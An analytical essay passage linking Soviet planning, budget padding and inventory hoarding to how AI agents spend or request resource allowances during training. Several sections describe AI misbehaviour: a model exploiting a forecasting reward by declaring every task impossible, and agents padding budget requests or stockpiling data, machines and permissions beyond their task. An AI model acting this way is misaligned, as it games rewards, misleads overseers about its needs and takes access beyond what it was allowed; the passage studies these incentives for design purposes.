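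The surge alone cannot show whether the expiry of funds or fear of a budget cut is the stronger motive, because both lead agencies to spend everything. The Justice Department's record suggests that expiry matters a great deal. The department was allowed to keep unspent money, and it carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006 even though Congress could see the savings. Senator Tom Coburn criticized them in 2008. If the department had mainly feared a cut, being allowed to keep the money would probably have made little difference.

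Canada has a similar problem. Its financial year ends on March 31, and the minister in charge of the Treasury Board called the rush to spend "March Madness". Canadian agencies can carry over up to 5% of their budgets.

### A limit or a charge for an AI agent

An allowance that expires at the end of a task gives an agent no reason to use less than the limit. In the first section's worked example, an agent with an allowance of 16 units would use all 16. If it were charged 1 per unit, it would use only 6.25, even with an allowance of 100.

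Unlike an agency, which can nearly always find something else worth buying with leftover money, an agent that has finished its task gains nothing from another tool call. If one rollout reaches the right answer in 3 calls and another does so in 18, both within the limit, they get the same score and training favors neither. The allowance therefore permits waste without encouraging it. The agent does have a reason to make more calls when it is unsure of its answer, because every extra check might help and carries no penalty.

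Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents under both kinds of rule. One rule gives 1 point for success within the limit and 0 otherwise. Another gives 1 point for success and subtracts the agent's use divided by twice the limit, with a maximum deduction of 1 point. The table applies these rules to a limit of 20 steps.

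| Rollout | Score with the limit only | Score with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 5 steps | 1 | 0.875 |
| Success in 20 steps | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success in 25 steps | 0 | 0.375 |
| Failure in 5 steps | 0 | −0.125 |
| Failure in 20 steps | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the charge, each unspent step is worth 0.025 points, so taking five more steps is worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points. This discourages an agent from continuing with a hopeless task, but it may also lead the agent to give up on a difficult one. Doubling the limit to 40 steps halves the charge per step, so a higher limit discourages waste less.

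Stating a price for an agent's tools creates a charge only if unspent money counts for something. In the experiment in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), the instructions give a language model $10,000 for 500 questions and state a price for each tool call. At $100 a call, the model can afford 100 calls. If the leftover dollars count for nothing, the price only limits the model to 100 calls.

### How language-model agents spend an allowance

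AI agents do not always use all the resources they are given. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, had an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro research hard questions on the web. It averaged 7.9 searches per question with a limit of 10, 13.8 with a limit of 30, and only 14.2 with a limit of 100. It often stopped because it concluded that it had the answer or was stuck, without a count of how many searches remained.

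The agent made more use of large allowances when the researchers showed it the remaining balance after each step. But in the same message they also told it to make the best use of the available resources, so the balance alone may not explain the change.

Lamb and colleagues had AI agents do everyday digital tasks in simulated apps, with limits on steps, calls to the apps, or tokens (the fragments of words that language models produce). They told the agents at every turn what the limit was and how much of it remained. Agents whose training rewarded only success used about the same amount whatever the limit. Agents trained with rewards that depended on the limit generally used more steps and tokens when the limit was higher, especially on hard tasks, so the limit worked partly as a guide to how much to use. Some of this extra use was worthwhile, since success generally rose with use.

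The number of app calls changed much less with the limit, possibly because the instructions for this version told agents not to make calls "just in case".

The charge from the first step reduced success only slightly. Across all the experiments, the success rate of agents trained with it averaged 3.75 percentage points below that of the best rule for each limit, compared with 3.33 for agents trained with only the limit. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so this small difference may be due to chance. No rule kept agents within the limit every time, so a strict limit would still require software that cuts them off.

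The agents also learned something like the Seattle Stomp. They could make several app calls in one step, and their instructions recommended doing so. Agents trained under three of the rules made about 1.9 calls per step when limited to 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when limited to 32. Agents trained only for success received the same instructions but made about one call per step. Combining calls is sensible unless the developers want to limit the calls themselves.

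The closest parallel to an agency's year is a test in which several tasks share one allowance. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at a time and limited them to 20% or 80% of what they would normally use. Based on each model's record on the same problems one at a time, the researchers calculated that dividing the allowance better would have solved more problems in 71 of 72 comparisons.

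Under the tight limit, models most often missed a solvable problem because they had used up their allowance on other problems. Under the looser limit, they more often stopped after partial progress. Neither pattern resembles the behavior of an agency that saves too much early in the year and then spends the remainder on poor projects. To test for a last-minute rush, researchers would have to compare the quality of an agent's final actions under a limit with the quality of its actions at the same stage without one.

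Agents are also slow to see that an attempt will fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded attempts by five models and then asked each model, at every stage of its own attempt, how much more it would need. All five underestimated this more often than they overestimated it. In attempts that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping when a model judged its task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent with only a limit has no reason to accept a lower success rate to save tokens, but a large enough charge per token would give it one.

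## Soviet output targets and padded budgets in firms

A US agency that saves money risks a smaller budget the next year. Soviet factory managers faced a similar risk, because a factory that beat its output target could expect a higher one. Both situations produce the ratchet effect, in which people produce or save less than they could to avoid a harder target or a smaller budget later.

### How Soviet planners set targets

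The Soviet state owned the factories and gave each one a plan, which usually set a target for the value of its output. Planners rarely knew what a factory could produce, so they set the target by adding something to what it had produced before. Russians called this planning "from the achieved level". *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005) surveys research in Stalin-era archives, which show how rough such methods were. One official described giving 100 units of supplies to one branch and 90 to another, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

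Managers had good reason to want a target low enough to meet even in a bad month. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet emigrants for his 1957 book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) summarizes his finding that a director whose factory missed its monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary.

Factories therefore understated how much they could produce and overstated the supplies they needed. Ministries did the same with Gosplan, the state planning commission, offering it modest targets while quietly giving their own factories harder ones. The planners suspected this. When the minister of heavy industry asked how factories met their plans with half the supplies they had requested, an official replied that his reports showed 102% of planned output from 40% of the supplies, and 103% from 40% the year before.

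Managers who missed a target could also report goods that their factory had not made, known in Russian as *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Emigrants told interviewers that small add-ons were common and large ones rare, partly because the buyer would notice the missing goods and had to be willing to keep quiet. After a secret decree against the practice in July 1946, prosecutors charged 249 people between October and January, and courts convicted 242 of them.

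Factories could raise their measured output in a way that looked legal by changing the product. Planners measured most output in rubles at fixed prices, but a new or modified product needed a new price, which they based on costs that the factory reported. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) compares official Soviet growth figures with estimates in which the US Central Intelligence Agency tried to remove the resulting inflation. From 1951 to 1987, machinery output grew 11.2% a year in the official figures and 5.6% in the agency's. For fuels the gap was only 0.1 percentage points, probably because coal and oil are much harder to redesign than machines.

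### What a ratchet does to a bonus

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how much a ratchet weakens a manager's incentive. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it. Planners add a share L of any overshoot to the next target:

next target = this target + L × (output − this target)

The table shows the effect of the factory producing one extra unit this year and then returning to its usual output, when L is 0.5 and the interest rate is 11% a year.

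| Year | Change in target | Change in bonus | Value of that change today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +b | +b |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.5b | −0.45b |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.25b | −0.20b |
| 4 | +0.125 | −0.125b | −0.09b |
| All later years | shrinking toward 0 | −0.125b in total | −0.07b |
| Total | | 0 | +0.18b |

The target rises by L in the second year. Because usual output is now lower relative to the target, the planners then remove a share L of the remaining rise each year. With an interest rate of r, the loss k years later is worth bL(1 − L)^(k−1)/(1 + r)^k today. Adding up all these losses gives bL/(L + r), so the extra unit is worth:

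b − bL/(L + r) = b/(1 + L/r)

With L = 0.5 and r = 0.11, this is about 18% of b. If each extra unit takes more effort than the last, the manager stops when the effort for another unit reaches 0.18b, even though the nominal reward for that unit is still b.

Before interest, the later losses add up to b, whatever L is. The bonus therefore works like an interest-free loan, and the manager gains only by having the money early. A smaller L lets the manager keep the loan longer, so the extra unit is worth 52% of b if L is 0.1. Revising the target less often has the same effect. If planners counted output and revised the target only once every five years, the interest rate per period would be about 69%, and the extra unit would be worth 58% of b even with L at 0.5.

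The formula assumes that the manager will stay long enough to face the higher targets. A manager who expects to leave next year can collect the whole bonus and pass those targets on to a successor.

Economists have disagreed about whether Soviet planners raised targets in response to higher performance. In 1980 David Granick argued from statistics that they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this. It uses East German data in which planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance, and it reinterprets the Soviet sources Granick used. Managers' incentive to hold back output depends on what they expect planners to do, so even an occasional ratchet could have had a large effect.

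### A bonus for honest forecasts

In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a bonus meant to make managers reveal how much their factories could produce. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) describes three stages. Planners proposed a tentative target and a bonus fund for meeting it. The factory then chose its own target, which raised or lowered the planned bonus. At the end of the year, the planners adjusted the bonus for any difference between the chosen target and actual output.

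Suppose a manager earns 2 for each unit forecast, plus 1 for each unit produced above the forecast, minus 3 for each unit below it. The factory can produce 100 units.

| Forecast | Bonus for the forecast | Adjustment | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 90 | 180 | +10 | 190 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 110 | 220 | −30 | 190 |
| 120 | 240 | −60 | 180 |

A manager whose forecast is too low can raise it and earn 2 instead of 1 on each added unit. Forecasting a unit that the firm then fails to produce earns 2 but incurs a penalty of 3. Managers earn the most by forecasting honestly whenever the rate for forecast output lies between the rate for surplus output and the penalty for a shortfall. The Soviet rules set the surplus rate at least 30% below the forecast rate and the penalty at least 30% above it.

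A manager who is unsure of future output should choose a forecast that the factory will meet with probability:

(penalty − forecast rate)/(penalty − surplus rate)

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, the best forecast has a one-half chance of being met, so it is the median of what the manager expects. If planners raise the penalty to 5, that chance becomes three quarters, and the manager forecasts less. The planners may want this lower forecast. Weitzman recommends setting the penalty in proportion to the harm of an unexpected shortage, which is greatest for basic materials that many other factories need. Managers who dislike risk will forecast even lower.

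Weitzman thought the scheme could also help the US government, which often pays contractors most of what a project costs, so they have little to lose from a misleading estimate. He suggested that the same kind of bonus could get a firm building an experimental nuclear reactor to estimate the cost honestly at the start.

### Why the scheme fails when planners use the forecasts

The table covers only one year. In the full scheme, a manager earns the forecast rate of 2 only on units above the planners' tentative target. If planners raise next year's tentative target by 10 without enlarging the bonus fund, the manager's bonus that year is 20 lower.

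Suppose planners add half of any increase in this year's forecast to next year's tentative target. A manager who honestly forecasts 100 instead of 80 gains 20 now and loses 20 next year. At 11% interest, that loss is worth 18 today, so the honest forecast is still slightly better for the manager. If the higher target lasts for a second year, the losses are worth 34 today, and the manager does better by forecasting 80.

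A manager who forecasts 80 but produces 100 still reveals that 100 was possible. If planners look at output as well as forecasts, the manager has to produce less too in order to hide this. Forecasting and producing 80 gives up a bonus of 40 this year, but it avoids a loss of 20 in each year that the higher target would have lasted. Avoiding that loss for three years is worth 49 today, more than the bonus, and the manager also saves the effort of producing the last 20 units.

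Weitzman acknowledged this problem but expected the new scheme to reduce it considerably, because planners were supposed to fix each year's targets and rates at the start of a five-year plan. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to two periods, with past performance affecting later targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, also considered the effects over time crucial to how such schemes work.

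The cure therefore required planners to keep a promise for five years, and Soviet planners had a poor record of keeping promises. Gregory and Harrison report that researchers searching the ministries' Stalin-era archives found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. All the others were drafts that almost any superior could change. In 1946 the aviation industry minister complained that it was "better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". These records long predate the 1971 reform, but Weitzman noted that authorities had also sometimes adjusted bonus schemes to even out payments among factories. Grigoriadis, in lecture notes on the scheme, concludes that it did not work in practice.

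### Padded budgets in firms

Managers in private firms can pad their requests for the same reasons. Budgetary slack is the gap between the resources a unit asks for and what it expects to need. It is hard to measure because only the unit knows what it expects. Michael Schiff and Arie Lewin, who studied company divisions in the 1960s, estimated that slack could be as much as 20% to 25% of budgeted operating expenses.

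Profit targets give indirect evidence of padding. Kenneth Merchant and Jean-François Manzoni's *The Achievability of Budget Targets in Profit Centers* (1989) studied 54 business units in 12 corporations and found that managers typically expected to meet their targets eight or nine years out of ten. But an easy target does not prove that the manager deceived anyone. Senior executives may prefer easy targets because they want profits they can count on.

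The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Corporate Budgeting Is Broken—Let's Fix It* (2001) that firms teach managers to lie by tying their pay to budget targets. Suppose a manager gets a bonus of 20 if the year's profit reaches 100, and in December it stands at 97. The manager can offer customers a discount to buy early, which adds 3 to this year's profit and takes 4 from next year's. The manager then gets the bonus, even though the discount reduces the firm's profit over the two years by 1. When negotiating the next target, the manager also has a strong incentive to say that 90 is the most the division can earn, because a lower target is easier to reach.

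Jensen proposed paying managers at a constant rate for what they achieve, whatever the target. At 0.2 per unit of profit, the manager in this example would gain 0.6 this year and lose 0.8 next year, so the discount would not be worth offering. The manager would also have no reason to misstate the division's prospects to get a bigger bonus.

Weitzman had considered a similar idea in 1976 but rejected it for planned economies, because planners need targets to know in advance who will produce what. In Jensen's version, a firm could still ask managers for forecasts and use them to coordinate its divisions, and managers should forecast more honestly because their bonuses don't depend on the forecasts. This answers much of Weitzman's objection, but a manager who wants more staff or a safety margin will still ask for too much money. The ratchet can also return if the firm lowers the pay rate after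 a good year.

Theresa Libby and Murray Lindsay surveyed North American companies for *Beyond Budgeting or Budgeting Reconsidered?* (2010) and found that most still used budgets for control and thought them worth having. These companies were fixing the problems with their budgets rather than abandoning them. This weakens the claim that budgets do more harm than good, although managers who run a budget process may not be the best judges of it.

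### Do firms punish good performance?

When a firm installs new equipment, neither it nor its workers know at first how much they can produce. A worker who produces a lot early on may show the firm that it can demand more. Bhaskar (2014) uses this case, from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, to explain why the ratchet appears in capitalist firms as well as Soviet ones.

In a laboratory experiment, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when neither workers nor firms faced competition. Competition nearly eliminated these effects, whether labor market conditions favored firms or workers. This makes sense when workers can leave, because a firm that demands too much from a productive worker may lose them to another firm.

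Trust can also reduce the ratchet effect. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* gives the example of two managers who have reached 10% profitability by the third quarter, against an annual target of 8%. A manager who fears a higher target lowers the final figure to 8.7% on average, while one who trusts the supervisor not to raise the target finishes at 10.2%.

Evidence from firms is less clear. The common belief that firms raise targets after success but do not lower them after failure is "only half true at best", according to an article from the London School of Economics. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) suggests that a higher target is not always harder to meet. In nine annual surveys of managers, from 2011 to 2019, firms did raise targets after good performance, but the managers then considered their new targets easier.

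Suppose a manager with a target of 100 achieves 110 and expects to achieve 110 again. If the firm raises the target to 105, the manager will still beat it more comfortably than someone who achieved 100 and kept a target of 100, so good performance leads to a target that is easier to beat the next year. This pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance and where firms could make more credible long-term commitments.

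This result rules out the ratchet effect in the surveyed firms, but it doesn't refute the logic of Weitzman's formula. The factory he considers produces one extra unit and then returns to normal, so any increase in its target makes the next year harder. The managers in the surveys may have performed well because their business had improved, and if so, they could meet a higher target without more effort. A developer who sets an AI agent's allowance from its past use would also have to judge whether a change in use was temporary or lasting.

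### People who ask for less than they could get

Jensen's argument and Weitzman's models assume that people misreport whenever it pays. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) tested this assumption in three experiments. Participants played managers who knew what production would cost and reported a cost to the firm, which could not check it. Managers earned more by reporting a higher cost.

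Participants often gave up money to report honestly or to exaggerate less than they could have. They generally did not lie more when lying paid more. They were less honest under a contract that gave the manager a smaller share of the surplus, so their honesty seems to have depended partly on whether they thought the contract was fair.

Later experiments identified conditions under which honesty matters less. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006) found that managers were less honest when the firm had precise information about the true cost than when it had rough information. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) compared budget requests that included a factual statement about cost with requests that did not. The statement reduced slack when the manager had the final say over the budget. It did not reduce slack further when a superior could reject the request, perhaps because participants then saw the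 request as an opening offer.

These experiments used small sums and short relationships, whereas a real manager may spend years in a firm where everyone pads. They still show that forecasts based only on payoffs will often overestimate slack. A firm that adds checks and penalties may lose some of the honesty that managers showed without them. One explanation for the extra lateness in the Haifa day-care centers is similar.

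### Can AI agents forecast what they need?

To request the right budget, an agent must forecast its needs accurately as well as report them honestly. In the *BAGEN* study, Lin and colleagues found that AI agents tend to underestimate what they still need to finish a task. They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on solving Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, searching for answers to questions, fixing software bugs, and managing a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks.

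The researchers asked each model for lower and upper bounds on what it would still need, which was tokens in the first three tasks and money, time and storage space in the warehouse task. The table shows how often the true amount fell within the bounds, counting only cases in which success was possible.

| Model | Puzzles | Search | Software bugs | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 35.9% |
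| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 36.5% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 17.3% |

Only one result exceeds 50%. The models tended to underestimate on every task and at every stage of their attempts. Gemini and Qwen gave the most optimistic estimates, and the two Claude models gave the most accurate ones. Skill at a task was only weakly related to skill at forecasting the resources it required. On the search task, for example, Opus answered the most questions correctly, but Sonnet gave better bounds.

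In the warehouse, the researchers compared the models' forecasts with a simple calculation that assumed spending would continue at its average rate so far. The models usually forecast storage space better, but the calculation often did as well for money. A developer may therefore be able to get a usable cost forecast without asking the agent, so the agent would have no chance to pad it.

Training improved forecasts to a limited extent. Lin and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of correct forecasts for the puzzles and then with reinforcement learning. The share of its bounds that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to 47%, and the midpoint of its bounds was typically off by 28%. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score on another. When the researchers used reinforcement learning alone, the model called every task impossible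 or gave answers in an invalid format. Rewarding forecasts thus created a new score to exploit, even though the model had no budget to gain or lose.

### Telling a bad forecast from padding

The forecasts in *BAGEN* did not affect what the models received, so inflating them would have brought no benefit, and most of the errors were underestimates. These errors are therefore not budgetary slack, which occurs only when an agent asks for more than it expects to need.

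Optimism and padding can hide each other. Suppose an agent expects to need 800 tokens but will actually need 1,000. If it asks for 1,000, the request will look honest, although it includes 200 tokens of padding. If it asks for 1,300, the developers will see 300 unused tokens, although the agent padded its request by 500. Comparing requests with actual use, as firms usually do with budgets, would therefore understate how much an optimistic agent pads.

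An experiment could separate forecasting error, precaution and padding by having a language model play a manager who requests a token budget. In the first version, the model would forecast its needs and get the same allowance whatever it answered, which would measure forecasting error. In the second, its request would set the allowance, but unused tokens would be worthless, so a higher request than in the first could be a reasonable precaution against running out. In the third, the model could use leftover tokens to score points on another task. If its request rose again, it would be padding to get resources for something else.

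Developers could also adapt the Soviet bonus to charge for tokens. They would subtract 2 points for each thousand tokens forecast and 3 for each thousand used beyond the forecast, and give back 1 for each thousand forecast but not used. An agent that needs 100,000 tokens would lose 200 points if it forecast correctly and 220 if it forecast either 80,000 or 120,000. This would discourage both forecasts that are too low and padded ones, and the agent would still lose fewer points if it found a way to use fewer tokens.

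The charge would have the same weakness as the original. If developers used each forecast to set the next allowance or price, an honest forecast could leave the agent with a smaller allowance or a higher price later. Whether a trained policy would learn to withhold honest forecasts depends on whether its training counts those later effects. Developers can avoid the problem by basing allowances on something the agent's forecasts do not affect, such as other agents' average use on the same kind of task.

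## Input hoarding by Soviet-type enterprises

Soviet factories overstated the inputs they needed and stored much of the excess. State firms in Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, whose economies followed the Soviet model, did the same. A penalty for acquiring resources should discourage an AI agent from taking more than its task requires, but these managers often had good reason to take extra because they could not rely on their suppliers.

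### Why factories kept so much

Weitzman writes in *Material Balances under Uncertainty* that factory managers would overspend on materials or overtime before they would miss their output target, which mattered more than their targets for cost, profit and the use of labor. An important factory that used up its materials could usually get an extra procurement order, and almost any organization "with a good story" could get a lower-priority one.

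Deliveries were unreliable partly because planners had poor information. They drew up a balance of expected supply and use for each major product, but they estimated use from rough averages of material per unit of output. When a product ran short, they supplied the most important users first, and the other factories had to stop work or find the material themselves. A manager could therefore lose the bonus after a month without steel, but risked little by keeping an idle pile of it. Managers hoarded even though the law allowed enterprises only short-term production stocks and left larger reserves to ministries and planners.

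Soviet enterprises also kept spare workers. If materials arrived in the last week of the month, a factory needed enough people to do most of the month's work in that week. Gregory and Harrison report that managers after the Second World War tolerated lateness and absence to keep workers' goodwill, and helped hide these offenses from the authorities. Many enterprises also ran workshops that made their own tools, castings and spare parts. A specialized factory could usually make these more cheaply, but the enterprise would have had to wait for them.

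### Kornai's soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai (1979), in *Resource-Constrained Versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, traced shortages of consumer goods, housing, materials and labor to common causes. A firm's physical resources, the demand for its product, or its budget can stop it from producing more. A tractor plant with buyers for 120 tractors but steel for only 80 is resource-constrained, so its manager stores steel. If the plant had more steel than it needed to supply its buyers, it would be demand-constrained and would keep finished tractors ready for the next customer. Kornai argued that resources were the usual limit in a classical socialist economy.

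A plant's budget should limit how much steel it buys, but under a soft budget constraint it expects not to be held to that limit. Kornai argued that the state covered firms' losses almost automatically, which made their demand nearly insatiable. He compared the economy to a hydraulic system from which firms pump out all the slack. Extra supplies do not end the shortage, because firms absorb them.

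The archives support his view of how budgets became soft. Gregory and Harrison report that industrial trusts were already moving money from profitable enterprises to loss-making ones in the mid-1920s. The government later extended this practice across industry to pursue its industrial and military plans whatever they cost, and it soon abandoned its attempts to tighten budgets by law.

The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin identified another cause. A bad project becomes worth finishing once the state has already spent money on it. Suppose a project worth 120 is expected to cost 100, but after spending the 100, the state finds that the project needs another 80. The state would have refused to pay 180 at the start, but it now gains by paying 80 for something worth 120. A manager who foresees this has less reason to control costs. Soviet military research, which the state funded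 in installments, followed this pattern.

The state was not always lenient. Managers had to lobby for subsidies, and officials sometimes cut funding arbitrarily. Officials also demoted or punished the managers of enterprises they kept open.

A cost penalty has a soft budget constraint if it does not apply to overruns. For example, the software around an agent might grant 10 more units whenever the agent uses up its allowance, without subtracting any points. Or the developers might waive the deduction for every rollout that completes the task. Either rule would remove the pressure to economize, even if the agent did not know the limit was soft, because successful rollouts that exceeded the allowance would score the same as successful rollouts that stayed within it.

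### How large the stocks were

*Long-term trends in inventory investment in traditional market and post-socialist economies* (Chikán, Kovács and colleagues, 2016) compares manufacturers' stocks of inputs with their stocks of finished products. In the early 1980s, the two were usually about equal in market economies. In the three socialist countries studied, input stocks were three to six times as large as stocks of finished products.

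| | Inputs | Unfinished goods | Finished products | Inputs ÷ finished products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1980–85 | 72.5% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 6.1 |
| Poland, 1980–85 | 63.0% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 4.5 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1980–85 | 56.7% | 24.7% | 18.6% | 3.1 |
| Hungary, 1991 | 63.0% | 13.4% | 23.6% | 2.7 |
| Poland, 1990 | 54.8% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 2.6 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1990 | 50.0% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 2.2 |

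Kornai's distinction predicts this pattern, in which buyers hold the stocks because selling is easy and buying is hard. Total stocks also grew quickly. Annual additions averaged 7.6% of national income in Hungary from 1970 to 1984 and 10.5% in the Soviet Union from 1970 to 1974. Chikán and colleagues put the rate in these economies at more than three to four times that of developed market economies, but warn that the data are patchy and not very reliable.

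The ratios of input stocks to finished-product stocks fell sharply as central planning ended. In Hungary, this was mostly because finished products' share of total stocks doubled, while the share of inputs fell by only about an eighth. Firms were finding it harder to sell their products, as Kornai would expect, but the figures do not show that they had stopped hoarding inputs by 1991.

### Supply agents, barter and the spread of shortage

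Enterprises sent out supply agents called *tolkachi* ("pushers") to find materials. According to Weitzman, if extra supplies existed anywhere in the system, these agents would find them. They sometimes got materials illegally through personal influence, known as *blat*. Enterprises also bartered, so a plant with spare copper might exchange it for the bearings it lacked. Barter gave enterprises another reason to hoard, because they could trade even materials they had no use for.

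Courts would not enforce unauthorized deals, so, according to Gregory and Harrison, the deals rested on a handshake and personal friendship. Superiors tolerated this trade because plans often failed to provide what factories needed. The minister of heavy industry told his managers that he would not accept missing deliveries as an excuse. But the authorities also kept these networks small, which limited barter's ability to move materials to where they were most useful.

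One factory's hoard made supply less reliable for the others, as a simplified version of Weitzman's balance shows. Suppose industry produces 60 units of materials and 40 of final products, and each unit of output uses 0.6 units of materials. Production then needs 60 units, and the planners have 65, including a reserve of 5. If every enterprise takes 10% extra for its own store, together they will try to take 66. At least one enterprise will run short, even though the planners had more than production needed, and it will want a larger store next time.

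The hoards also made the plans less accurate, since planners did not know who had what. The resulting stoppages were an externality, because a manager who stored steel made their own factory's supply more secure while other factories had to stop work. Teams within a firm can harm one another in the same way when they buy more computing quota than they need.

### Did officials create shortages on purpose?

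Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Pervasive Shortages under Socialism*, object that soft budgets cannot explain shortages of consumer goods, because households had to live within their means. They also doubt the older explanation that planners needed time to find the right prices, because the Soviet shortage of cars lasted for decades. They doubt another older explanation, that planners kept prices low to help the poor, because luxuries such as cars were also too cheap.

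They propose that officials created shortages to collect bribes. The state took nearly all of an industry's official profits, but it could not take bribes it did not know about. In their model, ministry officials and factory managers act together. If the industry sells Q units, D(Q) is the most that the last buyer will pay, and P is the official price, the industry collects:

total bribes = (D(Q) − P) × Q

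The table shows an example in which D(Q) is 10 − Q.

| Official price | Output that would meet demand at that price | Output that maximizes bribes | Bribe per unit | Total bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Raising the official price, the usual remedy for a shortage, reduces output from 4 to 3. The official price goes to the state, so it acts like a production cost for the people who collect the bribes. A minimum output quota would prevent this cut if the planners set it high enough.

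The archives provide little support for this theory. Gregory and Harrison report that Soviet producers constantly pushed for higher prices, whereas Shleifer and Vishny's model implies they should have wanted lower ones. Research by Byung-Yeon Kim also answers the objection about households. Kim found in planning records from after Stalin's death that firms diverted goods intended for shops into production, so soft budgets in industry could cause shortages for families whose own budgets were hard.

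Managers who took illegal payments often used them to get supplies they needed to meet the plan. This may have changed under Brezhnev, when plans became less demanding and private corruption may have grown. Most of the archival evidence predates 1953, so Shleifer and Vishny's theory could fit the later decades better.

The economist Stanislaw Gomulka pointed out that even generous budgets would run out if input prices could rise freely, so shortages can last only if prices are harder to negotiate than budgets.

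Economists have also disagreed about how general the shortage was. Richard Portes and David Winter estimated in 1980 that four Eastern European countries did not have persistent excess demand for consumer goods as a whole. There could still have been long queues for particular goods, since a country can have too few cars and too many shoes. But Kim also found that Soviet households saved a significant amount because they could not find enough to buy, which suggests a more general shortage in the later Soviet Union.

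Factories have reason to hoard inputs under either explanation of the shortage, but the remedies differ. If soft budgets cause the shortage, the state should stop covering factories' losses. If officials create it to collect bribes, Shleifer and Vishny suggest letting the industry keep enough of its official profits that it would rather sell openly.

### How much to keep in stock

Inventory theory has a simple rule for how much a careful manager should store. The relevant need is what the factory must take from its own store in a month, which varies more when deliveries are unreliable. One more unit in the store saves the cost of a shortage if the need exceeds the stock. Otherwise, it adds the cost of holding an unneeded unit. The manager should add units until:

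chance of having enough = shortage cost/(shortage cost + holding cost)

Suppose each missing unit costs 9 and each unneeded unit costs 1. The manager should then hold enough stock to meet the need in 90% of months. If the need has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 100 and a spread (standard deviation) of 20, the right stock is 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126. The table shows how this changes with the holding cost and the spread.

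| Holding cost | Spread of need | Stock | Chance of running short | Average shortfall | Average left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 126 | 10% | 0.9 | 26.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 113 | 25% | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 113 | 10% | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 106 | 10% | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 140 | 2% | 0.2 | 40.5 |

Tripling the holding charge reduces the stock by about as much as halving the spread in deliveries. But the higher charge does this by making the manager accept more shortages, while steadier deliveries reduce both the shortfall and the surplus. To bring the stock down to 106 through the charge alone, planners would have to raise the holding cost to about 5.4, and the factory would run short in 37% of months.

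The last row shows the effect of a soft budget constraint. The manager stores 140 units if the state pays four fifths of the holding cost, and the rule sets no upper limit on storage if the state pays the full cost.

A shared store would also reduce the surplus. Ten such factories hold separate stocks totaling 256 units above their combined average need. If their needs varied independently, a common store with 81 units above that average would cover all ten in 90% of months. Chikán and colleagues blame some of the excess stock in socialist economies on storing it separately at each user. But a common store works only if factories trust it and do not pad their requests. Soviet factories hoarded even though planners kept central reserves.

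### Agents with unreliable tools

An AI agent has a similar reason to stockpile if its tools sometimes fail, a service limits how often it can send requests, or its access may expire before it finishes. It might copy a whole database in case the connection drops, keep a rented machine running between jobs, or request permissions before it knows whether it will need them. When running out makes a rollout fail and the deduction for holding a spare unit is small, training favors stockpiling, even if the agent doesn't value resources for their own sake.

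For this kind of acquisition, making supply dependable may work better than raising the charge. Developers could repair unreliable tools, reserve some capacity for each agent, or grant permissions quickly when a task requires them. Granting access on request also gives developers more control than letting agents stockpile, because developers can refuse the next request but cannot easily recall data that an agent has copied.

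Dependable supply will not restrain an agent that has another reason to acquire extra resources, such as a higher score for each additional check of its answer, so a charge is still useful in that case. A charge can also make supply more dependable, because when one agent holds less, more is left for the others. To discourage hoarding in particular, developers could charge more for idle units than for units in use.

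### Experiments with agents that share a resource

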